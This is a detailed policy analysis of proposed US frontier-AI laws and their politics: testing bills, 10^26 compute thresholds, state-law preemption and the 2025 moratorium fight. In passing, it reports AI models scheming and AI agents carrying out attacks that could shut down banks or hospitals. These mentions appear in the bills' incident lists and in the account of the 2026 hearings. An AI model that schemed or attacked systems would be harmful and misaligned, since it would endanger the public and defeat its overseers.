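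Auditors and verification organizations would get access to whatever records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. A developer could require the yearly auditor to work on its premises and could forbid copying. This largely answers the objection that a central government collection of weights would attract spies. However, officials would depend on other people's tests, because they could not run the model themselves under this bill. They could order a very large developer to get another assessment, for instance to check a suspicious result.

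The bill also exempts the licensed organizations' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, whereas S. 2938 has no confidentiality rule of its own.

### What happens to state law

Unlike S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act would restrict state law. It would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, protect children, regulate how people use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

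This is narrower than the June draft, but it has no end date. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. The bill's wording is less clear, because a state could argue that obligations already in force are not "new". But the bill bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing ones.

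More seriously, the preemption clause has no compute threshold. It applies to developers of any "AI model", while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If a company trained a dangerous biology model with 10^24 operations, it would have no duties under the bill, and no state could pass a law specifically requiring AI developers to disclose the model's catastrophic risks. Congress could fix this by preempting state rules only for models the federal rules cover.

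The timing is also poor because preemption would begin when the bill became law, while the first frameworks and yearly audits would not be due for another year and licensed assessments could take longer. One supporter, quoted in a Trahan release on Capitol Releases, asked the sponsors to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready, a change that would be simple to draft and reasonable.

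### Trahan's update of November 19

Trahan released a summary of "her updated" FRONTIER Act on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The summary doesn't change H.R. 9925; a committee or the House would have to amend the bill, or its sponsors would have to introduce a new one. Obernolte's agreement would matter a great deal because he is the lead sponsor and Republicans control the House until the Congress ends in January.

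A separate bipartisan group published a plan the same day in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

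## Which models a 10^26 trigger reaches, and how each bill lets it change

Four federal proposals attach duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations: the 2024 bill from Romney's group, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Blackburn's draft and the FRONTIER Act. They differ in which models above that threshold they cover and in how they count operations.

| Proposal | Models covered above 10^26 operations | What counts toward the total |
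|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Models available to US users that are general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber | Training operations |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Any AI system | Training operations, with no rule for adding up separate runs |
| Blackburn's draft (2026) | Any AI system | Same as S. 2938 |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | General-purpose "foundation models" | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications |

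The last column matters most to a developer whose training compute is close to the threshold. Developers usually train a model in two stages: pretraining on a huge body of text, then reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for good results on tasks such as coding. The FRONTIER Act clearly counts the compute used in both stages, but it is debatable whether S. 2938 counts the second.

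### Who can change the number

Congress could change any of these thresholds by passing another law. S. 2938 adds another route, which Blackburn copied. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of an advanced system by rule, but the definition has no effect until "a joint resolution approving the rule is enacted into law". A joint resolution goes through the same process as a bill, including a possible filibuster and veto.

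If Congress had the votes to approve the Secretary's definition, it could enact its own without waiting for the Secretary. The Secretary's proposal would give members an expert text to vote on, and it could replace the compute test with a different kind of test, since the bill refers to a new definition and not just a new number. But nobody would have to bring the proposal to a vote. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would take a repeal resolution away from a committee that had not acted on it within ten legislative days, and Hawley and Blumenthal could have included a similar rule. Under the 2024 bill, officials could only have advised Congress on the definition.

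An agency that sets its own threshold can change it much faster. In October 2024 the Treasury Department finished a rule on American investment in Chinese technology companies, and the rule took effect in January 2025. It prohibits Americans from investing in a company that is developing an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. Investors have to notify Treasury about deals involving systems above 10^23. Treasury could change these numbers without a vote in Congress by publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a new rule.

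Congress gave this program a firmer legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, which Trump signed on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defense bill. The act directs Treasury to write regulations, and law firms disagree on whether it fixes a compute number. A number in the act would bind Treasury, as 10^26 would bind the Energy Department under S. 2938, but Treasury can keep adjusting any number the act leaves to regulation.

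Flexibility can also work against people who want thresholds. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, that used 10^26 operations to identify "controlled models". The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Unless changes require a vote in Congress, an Energy Secretary could similarly raise the threshold to 10^30, leaving the testing program with no models to test, or lower it enough to cover university laboratories.

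Congress also has options in between. It could let the Secretary choose any number between, say, 10^25 and 10^27, and reserve anything outside that range for itself. Or it could let a new definition take effect unless Congress voted to block it, which is roughly how the Congressional Review Act works for most agency rules. The second option would shift a good deal of power to the executive branch, because a president who liked the new definition could veto the resolution blocking it. That shift seems worthwhile given how quickly the number has become outdated.

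### Models above the line in 2025

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, searched in mid-2025 for every publicly disclosed model trained with at least 10^25 operations and found 33. It estimated that only two had passed 10^26, xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch called the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thought the true total was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so that model may not have passed 10^26.

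Epoch gave no training-compute figure for several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Based on their performance and the amount of hardware their developers owned, it judged that they had passed 10^25, but that doesn't establish whether they had passed 10^26.

Most developers don't publish how much compute they used to train their models, so researchers have to estimate it. If a company discloses the number of parameters and training tokens, or the number of chips and how long it used them, the calculation is fairly simple. Otherwise, Epoch compares the model's test scores with those of models whose training compute it knows. When Epoch tested this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high.

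An error of that size can change whether a bill covers a model near the threshold. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, which would exempt it from S. 2938. If that estimate were too low by a factor of 2.2, the real total would be 1.4 × 10^26, and OpenAI would owe at least a million dollars a day for releasing the model without joining the program.

Later in 2025 xAI released Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI lists this as the largest training run known to date. When Hawley introduced his bill that September, public evidence clearly placed one developer above the threshold and suggested that a few others were above it too.

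### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the start of 2027, its cautious scenario gave about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80. The researchers extended past trends in spending on the largest training run, hardware performance per dollar and the length of training runs. They then assumed that developers would spread compute among large and small models much as they had since 2010.

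These figures may be lower than the number of systems a law would cover. Epoch counted only notable models with a new training run of their own, so it counted DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built from it as one. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report for each substantially modified version.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. This suggests that compute had grown more slowly than outsiders assumed, at least at Anthropic. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, quotes the further statement that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the totals include reinforcement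 learning. This rules out the most obvious explanation for the low totals, that Anthropic had counted only pretraining.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have passed 10^26, and guesses that they did. If so, S. 2938 would make Anthropic a covered developer because of those models, although most of its other 2026 models would fall below the threshold. But Nesov is inferring this from outside the company, and his earlier guess of about 3 × 10^26 for some of the smaller Claude models now looks several times too high.

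Kaplan's disclosure also doesn't fit Epoch's cautious scenario, in which few models are covered because AI progress disappoints investors and spending levels off. Progress in 2026 was extraordinary, yet one of the companies responsible for it kept most of its models below the threshold.

Nobody outside the companies can say how many models are above the threshold. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that Epoch's indirect estimates can be off by a factor of up to 30, and that almost none of the leading models of the past year have even a rough estimate. So a model that Epoch estimated at 3 × 10^25 operations might have taken anywhere from 10^24 to 9 × 10^26. The Energy Department could not identify covered developers from public information alone.

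### A sixfold gain every year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, through better model designs, better training data and better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many tests into a single scale of ability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. By their estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level falls to about a sixth each year. If a capability costs 10^26 operations today, its cost after t years is:

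C(t) = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

The training compute required falls tenfold roughly every 15 months, to about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The two-year figure is about a third of what Alibaba used to train Qwen-2.5 72B, a mid-sized model from 2024 that anyone can download.

Suppose that in January 2026 a developer needs exactly 10^26 operations to train a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Any larger run would bring the developer into the Energy Department's program. A year later, a competitor can train an equally dangerous model with a sixth of the compute, and could release it or publish its weights without telling the department.

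The estimate has some weaknesses. It is an average over general abilities, and knowledge of virology may not follow the average. It also depends on which models one compares, because if the first model to reach some level used compute inefficiently, later ones look like a huge improvement. And some of the gains work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example in which a technique makes training four times as efficient in a run of 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20. A developer trying to reproduce an old capability in a much smaller run would lose part of the benefit, so the compute needed may fall more slowly in the second and third years than the formula implies. Even if it fell only threefold a year, it would drop below 10^25 operations in just over two years,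 well within the seven-year life of the testing program.

Supporters of a threshold can reply that the first dangerous model matters most. If the first model with some capability has to be large, the Energy Department would learn of the capability by testing that model, and the government would have perhaps a year to prepare before smaller developers caught up. This is a good argument, but it was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because it depends on new capabilities appearing above the threshold, and Kaplan wrote that some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below it.

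Epoch AI (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020, as developers have used more and better chips and trained for longer. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable, because ordinary large runs pass it. It also misses more and more models that would have alarmed people when Congress chose the number.

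No single update to the threshold can solve both problems, because one requires lowering it and the other requires raising it. Officials would have to divide the threshold by six each year to keep covering the same level of capability, or multiply it by five each year to keep covering only the largest runs. Starting from 10^26, the threshold after one year would be 1.7 × 10^25 in the first case and 5 × 10^26 in the second, a 30-fold difference that would grow to 900-fold after two years. Congress would have to choose between these goals before giving anyone the power to update the number.

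Lowering the threshold would cover many more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25, the European Union's threshold, by the end of 2028. The Energy Department could not examine that many closely without new funding.

If the aim is to cover the largest runs, Congress could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far, so that it would rise automatically as runs grow. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, low enough to include GPT-4.5 by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's median projection has only 11 notable models that close to the largest run in 2030. But a company's duties would depend on how much compute a rival had used, which companies keep secret, and one enormous, wasteful run could exempt every other developer.

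### Triggers based on what a model can do

The obvious alternative is to regulate models by their abilities. For example, a company would have duties only if its model could help a novice make a weapon, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

A capability trigger would require someone to test a model to find out whether it needs the full evaluation. The developer can't know the score in advance, as it can with training compute, and it would have a reason to run the tests poorly. Such a trigger is still possible. The developer could run a short set of government-approved screening tests, and only a model that did well on them would go to the Energy Department for the full evaluation. Lying about the results would have to carry a heavy penalty.

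Another problem with tests is how quickly they become outdated. Ho and colleagues note that most AI benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, so a statute naming a particular test and score would hold up no better over time than the 10^26 threshold. Their method of putting different tests on one scale would help, because officials could replace an old test without changing the level that triggers the duties. But general ability is only a rough guide to danger, since a model could be excellent at law and literature and know very little about pathogens.

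OpenAI and Anthropic have been discussing pretraining loss, a measure somewhere between compute and capability. It tracks how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this measure and proposed that each lab set limits based partly on it. A lab would not cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's record.

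Loss would solve much of the efficiency problem, because it falls whether a developer uses more compute or better methods. Developers can also forecast it roughly before pretraining ends. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of what makes them good at coding and science, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. Congress would also have to require every company to measure loss on the same text, since some text is easier to predict. Pachocki and Kaplan were writing about voluntary limits, and so far loss looks better suited to those than to a law with heavy fines.

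### Triggers based on the company

A law could instead cover every model from any developer whose revenue or spending exceeds a set amount. Auditors already check both figures in company accounts. This trigger would also avoid disputes over whether two training runs produced one system or two.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). A developer that spends this much is building frontier AI, even if most of its models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of the money surely goes to running finished models for customers, so a law that used development spending as a trigger would have to specify how to separate out that cost.

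Dollar thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, so a threshold of $1 billion a year would have missed it, though it was already one of the leading developers. Its spending has since grown about fourfold a year, and a number that looks high today could soon cover many ordinary technology companies. The larger weakness is that a company trigger would miss a small team that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which improving efficiency makes possible.

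### "And" or "or"

Legislators can combine these triggers, and requiring a developer to meet all of them covers fewer companies than requiring only one. California's SB 1047 of 2024 would initially have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute number, while the cost requirement would have stayed in the statute. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and later signed the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). His stated objection was that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the most expensive ones. Adding a cost requirement to a compute threshold can only leave more of those smaller models uncovered.

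The FRONTIER Act likewise applies its revenue and spending tests only to developers that already have a model above 10^26. A company with billions in revenue would therefore have no duties under the act if it kept every model just below that threshold.

Treasury's investment rule is closer to an "or" test, prohibiting investment in a Chinese developer if its system passes the compute threshold or is meant for uses such as military targeting or mass surveillance, however little compute went into it. A testing law could similarly cover any developer that either trained a model above 10^26 operations or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI development. That would bring in models like Anthropic's smaller ones without burdening a start-up, but it would not cover a dangerous model built cheaply by an unknown team.

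### Compute as a first filter

Much of this criticism is weaker if compute is only a first filter for choosing which models to evaluate, as Heim and Koessler propose. An imperfect threshold would then do little harm, because a large but harmless model would pass its evaluation and its developer could proceed.

S. 2938 follows this plan fairly well, except that officials could demand a model's weights and training data before they had any sign of danger. The department could reduce that burden by running a short screening test first and asking for the weights only if the results were worrying.

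But a filter like this corrects only one kind of mistake. Evaluation will show that a harmless model caught by the threshold is harmless, but a dangerous model that the threshold misses is not evaluated, so nobody finds out. Such misses become more common as training gets more efficient, so the filter argument helps least with the 10^26 threshold's greatest weakness.

Heim and Koessler also make their defense of compute thresholds conditional on regulators updating them as the technology changes and using other metrics alongside them. Hawley and Blumenthal made their threshold very difficult to update and included no other metrics, though they wanted the Energy Department's plan for permanent oversight to address improvements in efficiency.

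A modest amendment on reporting would help more than a new threshold. It could require any developer spending above a set amount on AI to tell the department how much compute it used to train each new model, even below the threshold, and how the model did on a few screening tests. The department could then see whether dangerous abilities were appearing at 5 × 10^25 or 10^25 operations and call in models of concern for review. This would be a small burden on developers, who already know their compute totals. Ritchie argues that they could publish these by the end of the day if they wanted to.

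## Who backed compute-triggered duties, and who stopped them

Researchers disagree about whether 10^26 is the right threshold, but the politicians who fought over these bills rarely mentioned it. The senators and groups who backed the bills were worried about jobs, children, catastrophes and the power of large technology companies. Many of them first took the same side in the summer of 2025, in a fight over state AI laws that had nothing to do with compute.

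### The fight over the state moratorium

The House had passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Such a bill can't be filibustered, so the Senate can pass it with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule limits it to provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to grants for AI and broadband. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) recounts how this backfired. The bill had $500 million in new money for AI, but advocacy groups warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion federal broadband program.

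Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state laws helped China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it from the White House.

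Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws came from both parties. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among them. Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, adds unions, consumer groups, civil rights groups and faith-based organizations. Among Republican senators, News From The States expected Hawley, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Jerry Moran to vote against the moratorium. Moran had co-sponsored Romney's compute bill six months earlier.

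The loudest opponents on the right were Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser and popular podcast host, and Mike Davis, a conservative activist. Davis went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", as Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports. He also said he had texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Trump never commented specifically on the ban, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025).

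Blackburn objected because she feared the moratorium would block Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids using AI to mimic musicians' voices without their consent, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Maria Cantwell called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

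Late on June 30, Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell, Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Susan Collins of Maine in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early the next morning, and even Cruz voted for it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against.

### What the 99 senators voted for

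The stated purpose of *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) was "To strike the section relating to support for artificial intelligence", and it did nothing else. The vote therefore did not show support for federal duties on developers, since a senator who opposed every federal AI rule could vote for the amendment to protect their state's powers or broadband money.

The margin probably exaggerates even the opposition to the moratorium. The provision had seemed on its way to passing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Techyes reports that Republican staffers and lobbyists tracking the votes credited Bannon and Davis with turning almost the whole party in a day. But once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was doomed, and a senator gained nothing by voting to keep it. That is presumably why Cruz voted against his own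 proposal.

Later sponsorship of federal duties is a better test, and by the spring of 2026 only three of the 99 senators had sponsored S. 2938. That is very few, even though sponsorship understates support because many senators vote for bills they never sponsor.

The vote helped the compute bills indirectly, because it showed that companies that wanted a single national rule would have to offer something in return for preemption. In the statement Hendrix quotes, Blackburn said Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed federal ones to replace them. Her two examples, the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law, don't deal with frontier models. But Blackburn's draft and the FRONTIER Act both try to make this kind of exchange, and both include duties for models above 10^26 operations.

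### The sponsors' reasons

Hawley said he introduced S. 2938 because Congress was putting ordinary Americans behind the technology industry. He said in his office's release that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI". On X, he put American jobs first, according to Reason. Two months earlier, he and Blumenthal had introduced a bill against training AI on copyrighted work without permission, so the testing bill continued a joint campaign against large technology companies.

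Blumenthal argued more like a consumer advocate. He complained that AI companies were selling products that "often lack basic due diligence and testing", and he wanted a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. The two senators' concerns overlap a great deal, as shown by their bill's odd list of adverse incidents, which includes both job losses and scheming by AI models.

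Blackburn's allies describe her aims as protecting the "4 Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. Testing frontier models doesn't fit well under any of these, except perhaps communities. She adopted the Hawley–Blumenthal program as one title of a package that was mostly about other things.

Bannon's position is less clear. He fought the moratorium, and in September 2026 he appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington with Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Trahan, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Neither is an endorsement of S. 2938. Davis endorsed Blackburn's draft, calling it "a major MAGA victory", but his statement doesn't mention the testing program.

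Romney's group of national-security moderates wanted to stop terrorists and hostile states from using AI to build weapons, and said little about jobs. Its remaining members would be natural allies for Hawley and Blumenthal, but none has sponsored S. 2938. One reason may be the bill's broad list of harms, since a senator who worries about bioweapons may not want the Energy Department to study labor markets.

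AI-safety organizations were the most enthusiastic about testing itself. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails", according to MacKenzie. MIRI went further than the sponsors and valued the bill as a foundation for preventing the premature development of superintelligence.

### Endorsing a bill without endorsing 10^26

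Hawley and Blumenthal don't mention the threshold in their statements about the bill. Hawley refers only to "the most advanced AI systems", and Carson speaks of developers "at the highest level". MIRI's author examines the bill's strengths and weaknesses in some detail without discussing the number.

*Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in April 2026, names 23 supporters, none of whom mentions compute. Only one, Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, mentions Energy Department testing. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praises the draft's provisions on "model evaluation" more generally. Ten of the 23 represent creators and publishers, including the Recording Industry Association of America and the Authors Guild.

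The clearest endorsement of the threshold came from Romney's group, which chose it deliberately in its April 2024 framework but wanted regulators to revisit it regularly. MIRI's list of complaints about S. 2938 does not mention the threshold, so its author presumably found it acceptable. A songwriters' association supports Blackburn's copyright rules but has taken no position on how Congress should identify a dangerous model, so its support for those rules is not an endorsement of the threshold.

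This should make the threshold easier to fix. Hawley and Blumenthal could probably add a spending test, or let the Secretary adjust the number within limits, without losing supporters. Opponents might not care either, since most of them object to compulsory testing whatever the threshold.

### Answering the argument about China

Hawley mostly declined to argue on the administration's terms, and his statement on S. 2938 doesn't mention China. Roll Call reports that at a hearing he chaired on September 30, 2026, he compared AI agents to other products and said that the maker of a reckless one should be responsible if it shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital emergency room. On this view, the race with China doesn't excuse an AI developer any more than it would excuse the maker of a defective car.

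In its opening section, S. 2938 lists "economic competitiveness" among the things that rapidly advancing AI puts at risk. The bill doesn't explain how, so a reader could take the risk to be anything from stolen model weights to monopoly.

Some conservatives wanted to beat China in AI but disagreed about how to do it. One agreed that everyone in the movement shared that goal, but told the Associated Press after the moratorium failed, "I just think we have different prescriptions." MIRI rejected the race itself because it believed that winning would not protect against superintelligence. It wanted domestic institutions partly to make the United States more credible in negotiating international limits.

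Other backers argued that testing would help America win. Colson said Blackburn's draft "extends our competitive advantage", and Carson said that leading requires "rules of the road that build public trust in adopting AI". Frazier and Rozenshtein developed this argument most fully. They expect the military and private companies to hold off on using the most powerful models until they trust them to work reliably and stay under control. They also note that public opposition has already slowed or stopped some of the infrastructure projects AI companies need. A country that understands its models better could therefore use them sooner.

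This is plausible, but it supports testing in general, not necessarily compulsory testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein themselves proposed more research funding, voluntary agreements between companies, and a quarterly government survey of what the leading models can do, including models that companies use only internally. The survey would rely on the Defense Production Act, as Biden's reporting rule did. S. 2938 would also do less for public trust than Carson's argument requires, because its tests are classified and the department need not publish the results. It would do more for the trust of military buyers, who have clearances.

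A stronger version of the argument concerns theft. A government that tests a model learns how valuable it would be to an enemy, and can press the developer to guard it accordingly. Preventing theft was a main theme of Romney's bill, which had a security standard for model weights. Hawley and Blumenthal left that standard out of S. 2938, which weakens this argument for their bill.

### The Coons–Cotton resolution

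Competition with China also made compute itself a subject of legislation. On November 6, 2025, five weeks after Hawley introduced S. 2938, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced *S. Res. 490* (US Senate, 2025), a resolution on American dominance in AI. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, were among its first sponsors.

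The US Senate's *Affirming the critical importance of preserving the United States’ advantage* describes AI dominance as a matter of talent, energy and compute. It argues that China has advantages in talent and energy, while the United States has a clear lead in compute. The sponsors estimate that American companies produce 43 to 120 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, counting the number of chips and their quality. They call China's shortage of compute "the main impediment to its progress".

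The resolution praises the AI Action Plan, supports export controls, and asks the government to make sure American developers get advanced chips before Chinese buyers do. It would put no duties on those developers and, as a simple resolution, would have no legal force.

It had a practical target, though. Trump had said he was considering letting a chip company sell advanced chips to China, which Coons called a "tragic mistake", according to Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025). A month later Coons and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a bill to write the existing limits on such sales into law. Ricketts credited America's lead largely to "our dominance of global compute power", according to his office's *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025). Here senators from both parties used concern about China to argue for restricting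 what an American company could sell, so that concern didn't always lead to less regulation.

The resolution and S. 2938 rest on a similar premise, that compute gives an AI system its military value. If so, a very large training run is a sensible reason for the government to take an interest in the result. Cotton and Coons applied the same premise to keeping compute away from China. A senator could easily support both policies, but chip controls were much easier to support in 2025 because they let national-security moderates act on compute without requiring anything of American AI developers.

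Chip controls can't replace testing. The sponsors cite a projection that Chinese companies would make no more than 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, all of them together would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and a company with a tenth of them would need about 290 days. Limits on chips reduce how many large models China can train and how widely it can use them, but they would not keep Chinese developers below the threshold, and they provide no information about whether an American model is dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure that it reached the frontier with less than 10^26 operations weakens the case for both policies, because it means compute matters less than either group of senators assumed.

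### The case against, and who made it

The White House's tone grew more hostile as the warnings about AI became more serious. In September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly shared fears about existential risks, Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Roll Call also quotes his more substantial argument that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

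He has a point. Paul Ohm of Georgetown told Hawley's hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could hold AI companies accountable in civil courts. But Ohm also saw gaps. These powers mostly depend on somebody finding out what a company has done, and none of them requires officials to examine each frontier model before its release.

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" and that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China. Hawley and Blumenthal had not proposed a moratorium in S. 2938, but a testing program with no funding or deadline could still delay releases, and Johnson could reasonably worry about that.

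The administration preferred promises from AI companies to legal duties. On September 29, 2026, AI company executives met Trump and Johnson and signed safety commitments, including "layers of controls and audits". Trump called them "morally binding". Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, replied the next day that Congress needed to make sure such commitments were "not just empty declarations".

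Republican senators' views varied more than the White House's position suggests. At Hawley's hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed keeping up with China, but Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked witnesses about transparency and incident reporting. Tillis rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, with consequences for companies that broke them, and thought Congress could then put some of those rules into law. This approach is appealing because the companies know the technology best, but it also lets them decide which rules Congress starts from.

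The free-market magazine *Reason* also questioned Hawley's main argument, saying that the likelihood of AI soon replacing workers is "overblown". If so, Congress has less cause to rush, but the objection doesn't address the risks from weapons and loss of control.

The industry's position on S. 2938 is less clear than its position on the moratorium. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) predicted that the AI industry's opposition would hinder the bill, without naming a company. OpenAI told Roll Call in the fall of 2026 that it wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but it did not endorse the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Altman declined Hawley's invitation to testify, which the company said had arrived only the Friday before.

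### Money on both sides

The public can't tell how much companies have spent for or against S. 2938. Federal lobbying reports give a company's total spending for each quarter and the bills its lobbyists discussed, but not the amount spent on each bill.

Campaign money is easier to trace, but it concerns AI policy as a whole. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor who had also supported the moratorium. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards. Carson, who had praised S. 2938, helps run Public First Action.

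Those opening sums favor light regulation by about five to one. But money didn't decide the moratorium vote, which Microsoft and Meta lost because of opposition from a podcast's listeners, a group of governors and the country music industry. Money may matter more for a bill like S. 2938, because few voters have heard of it and companies only need to keep it from advancing.

### A year in the Commerce Committee

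The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Hawley and Blumenthal, its only sponsors for nearly six months, do not sit on that committee. Blackburn joined them in March 2026, the same week she released her own draft. She sits on the committee and chairs one of its subcommittees, so Chemical Facility Security News said the bill might get a hearing. In June, Congress's record of the bill still listed the referral as the latest action.

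The lack of a markup is weak evidence by itself that Cruz, the committee's chairman, blocked compute-triggered duties, since his own SANDBOX Act hasn't had one either. He had also said the committee was working on a possible AI markup and needed bipartisan agreement.

The attacks by AI agents gave the sponsors a second chance. In their September 2026 letter, which Solender obtained, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote and argued that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do. Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". This argument was much milder than the one he had made a year earlier, and probably better suited to Republicans. At the September 30 hearing, Blumenthal again urged his colleagues to support the bill. But Hawley's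 subcommittee is part of the Homeland Security Committee, so he could not advance the bill there, only publicize it.

Senate leaders focused on a different AI bill. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on it with Klobuchar, and Cruz had joined them. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described it as the bill most likely to lead to action that year, but also reported disputes over how far it should go. Stan reported that the negotiators' draft included the power to block unsafe models. Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, opposed a light-touch approach, as well as preemption if the federal standard was weak.

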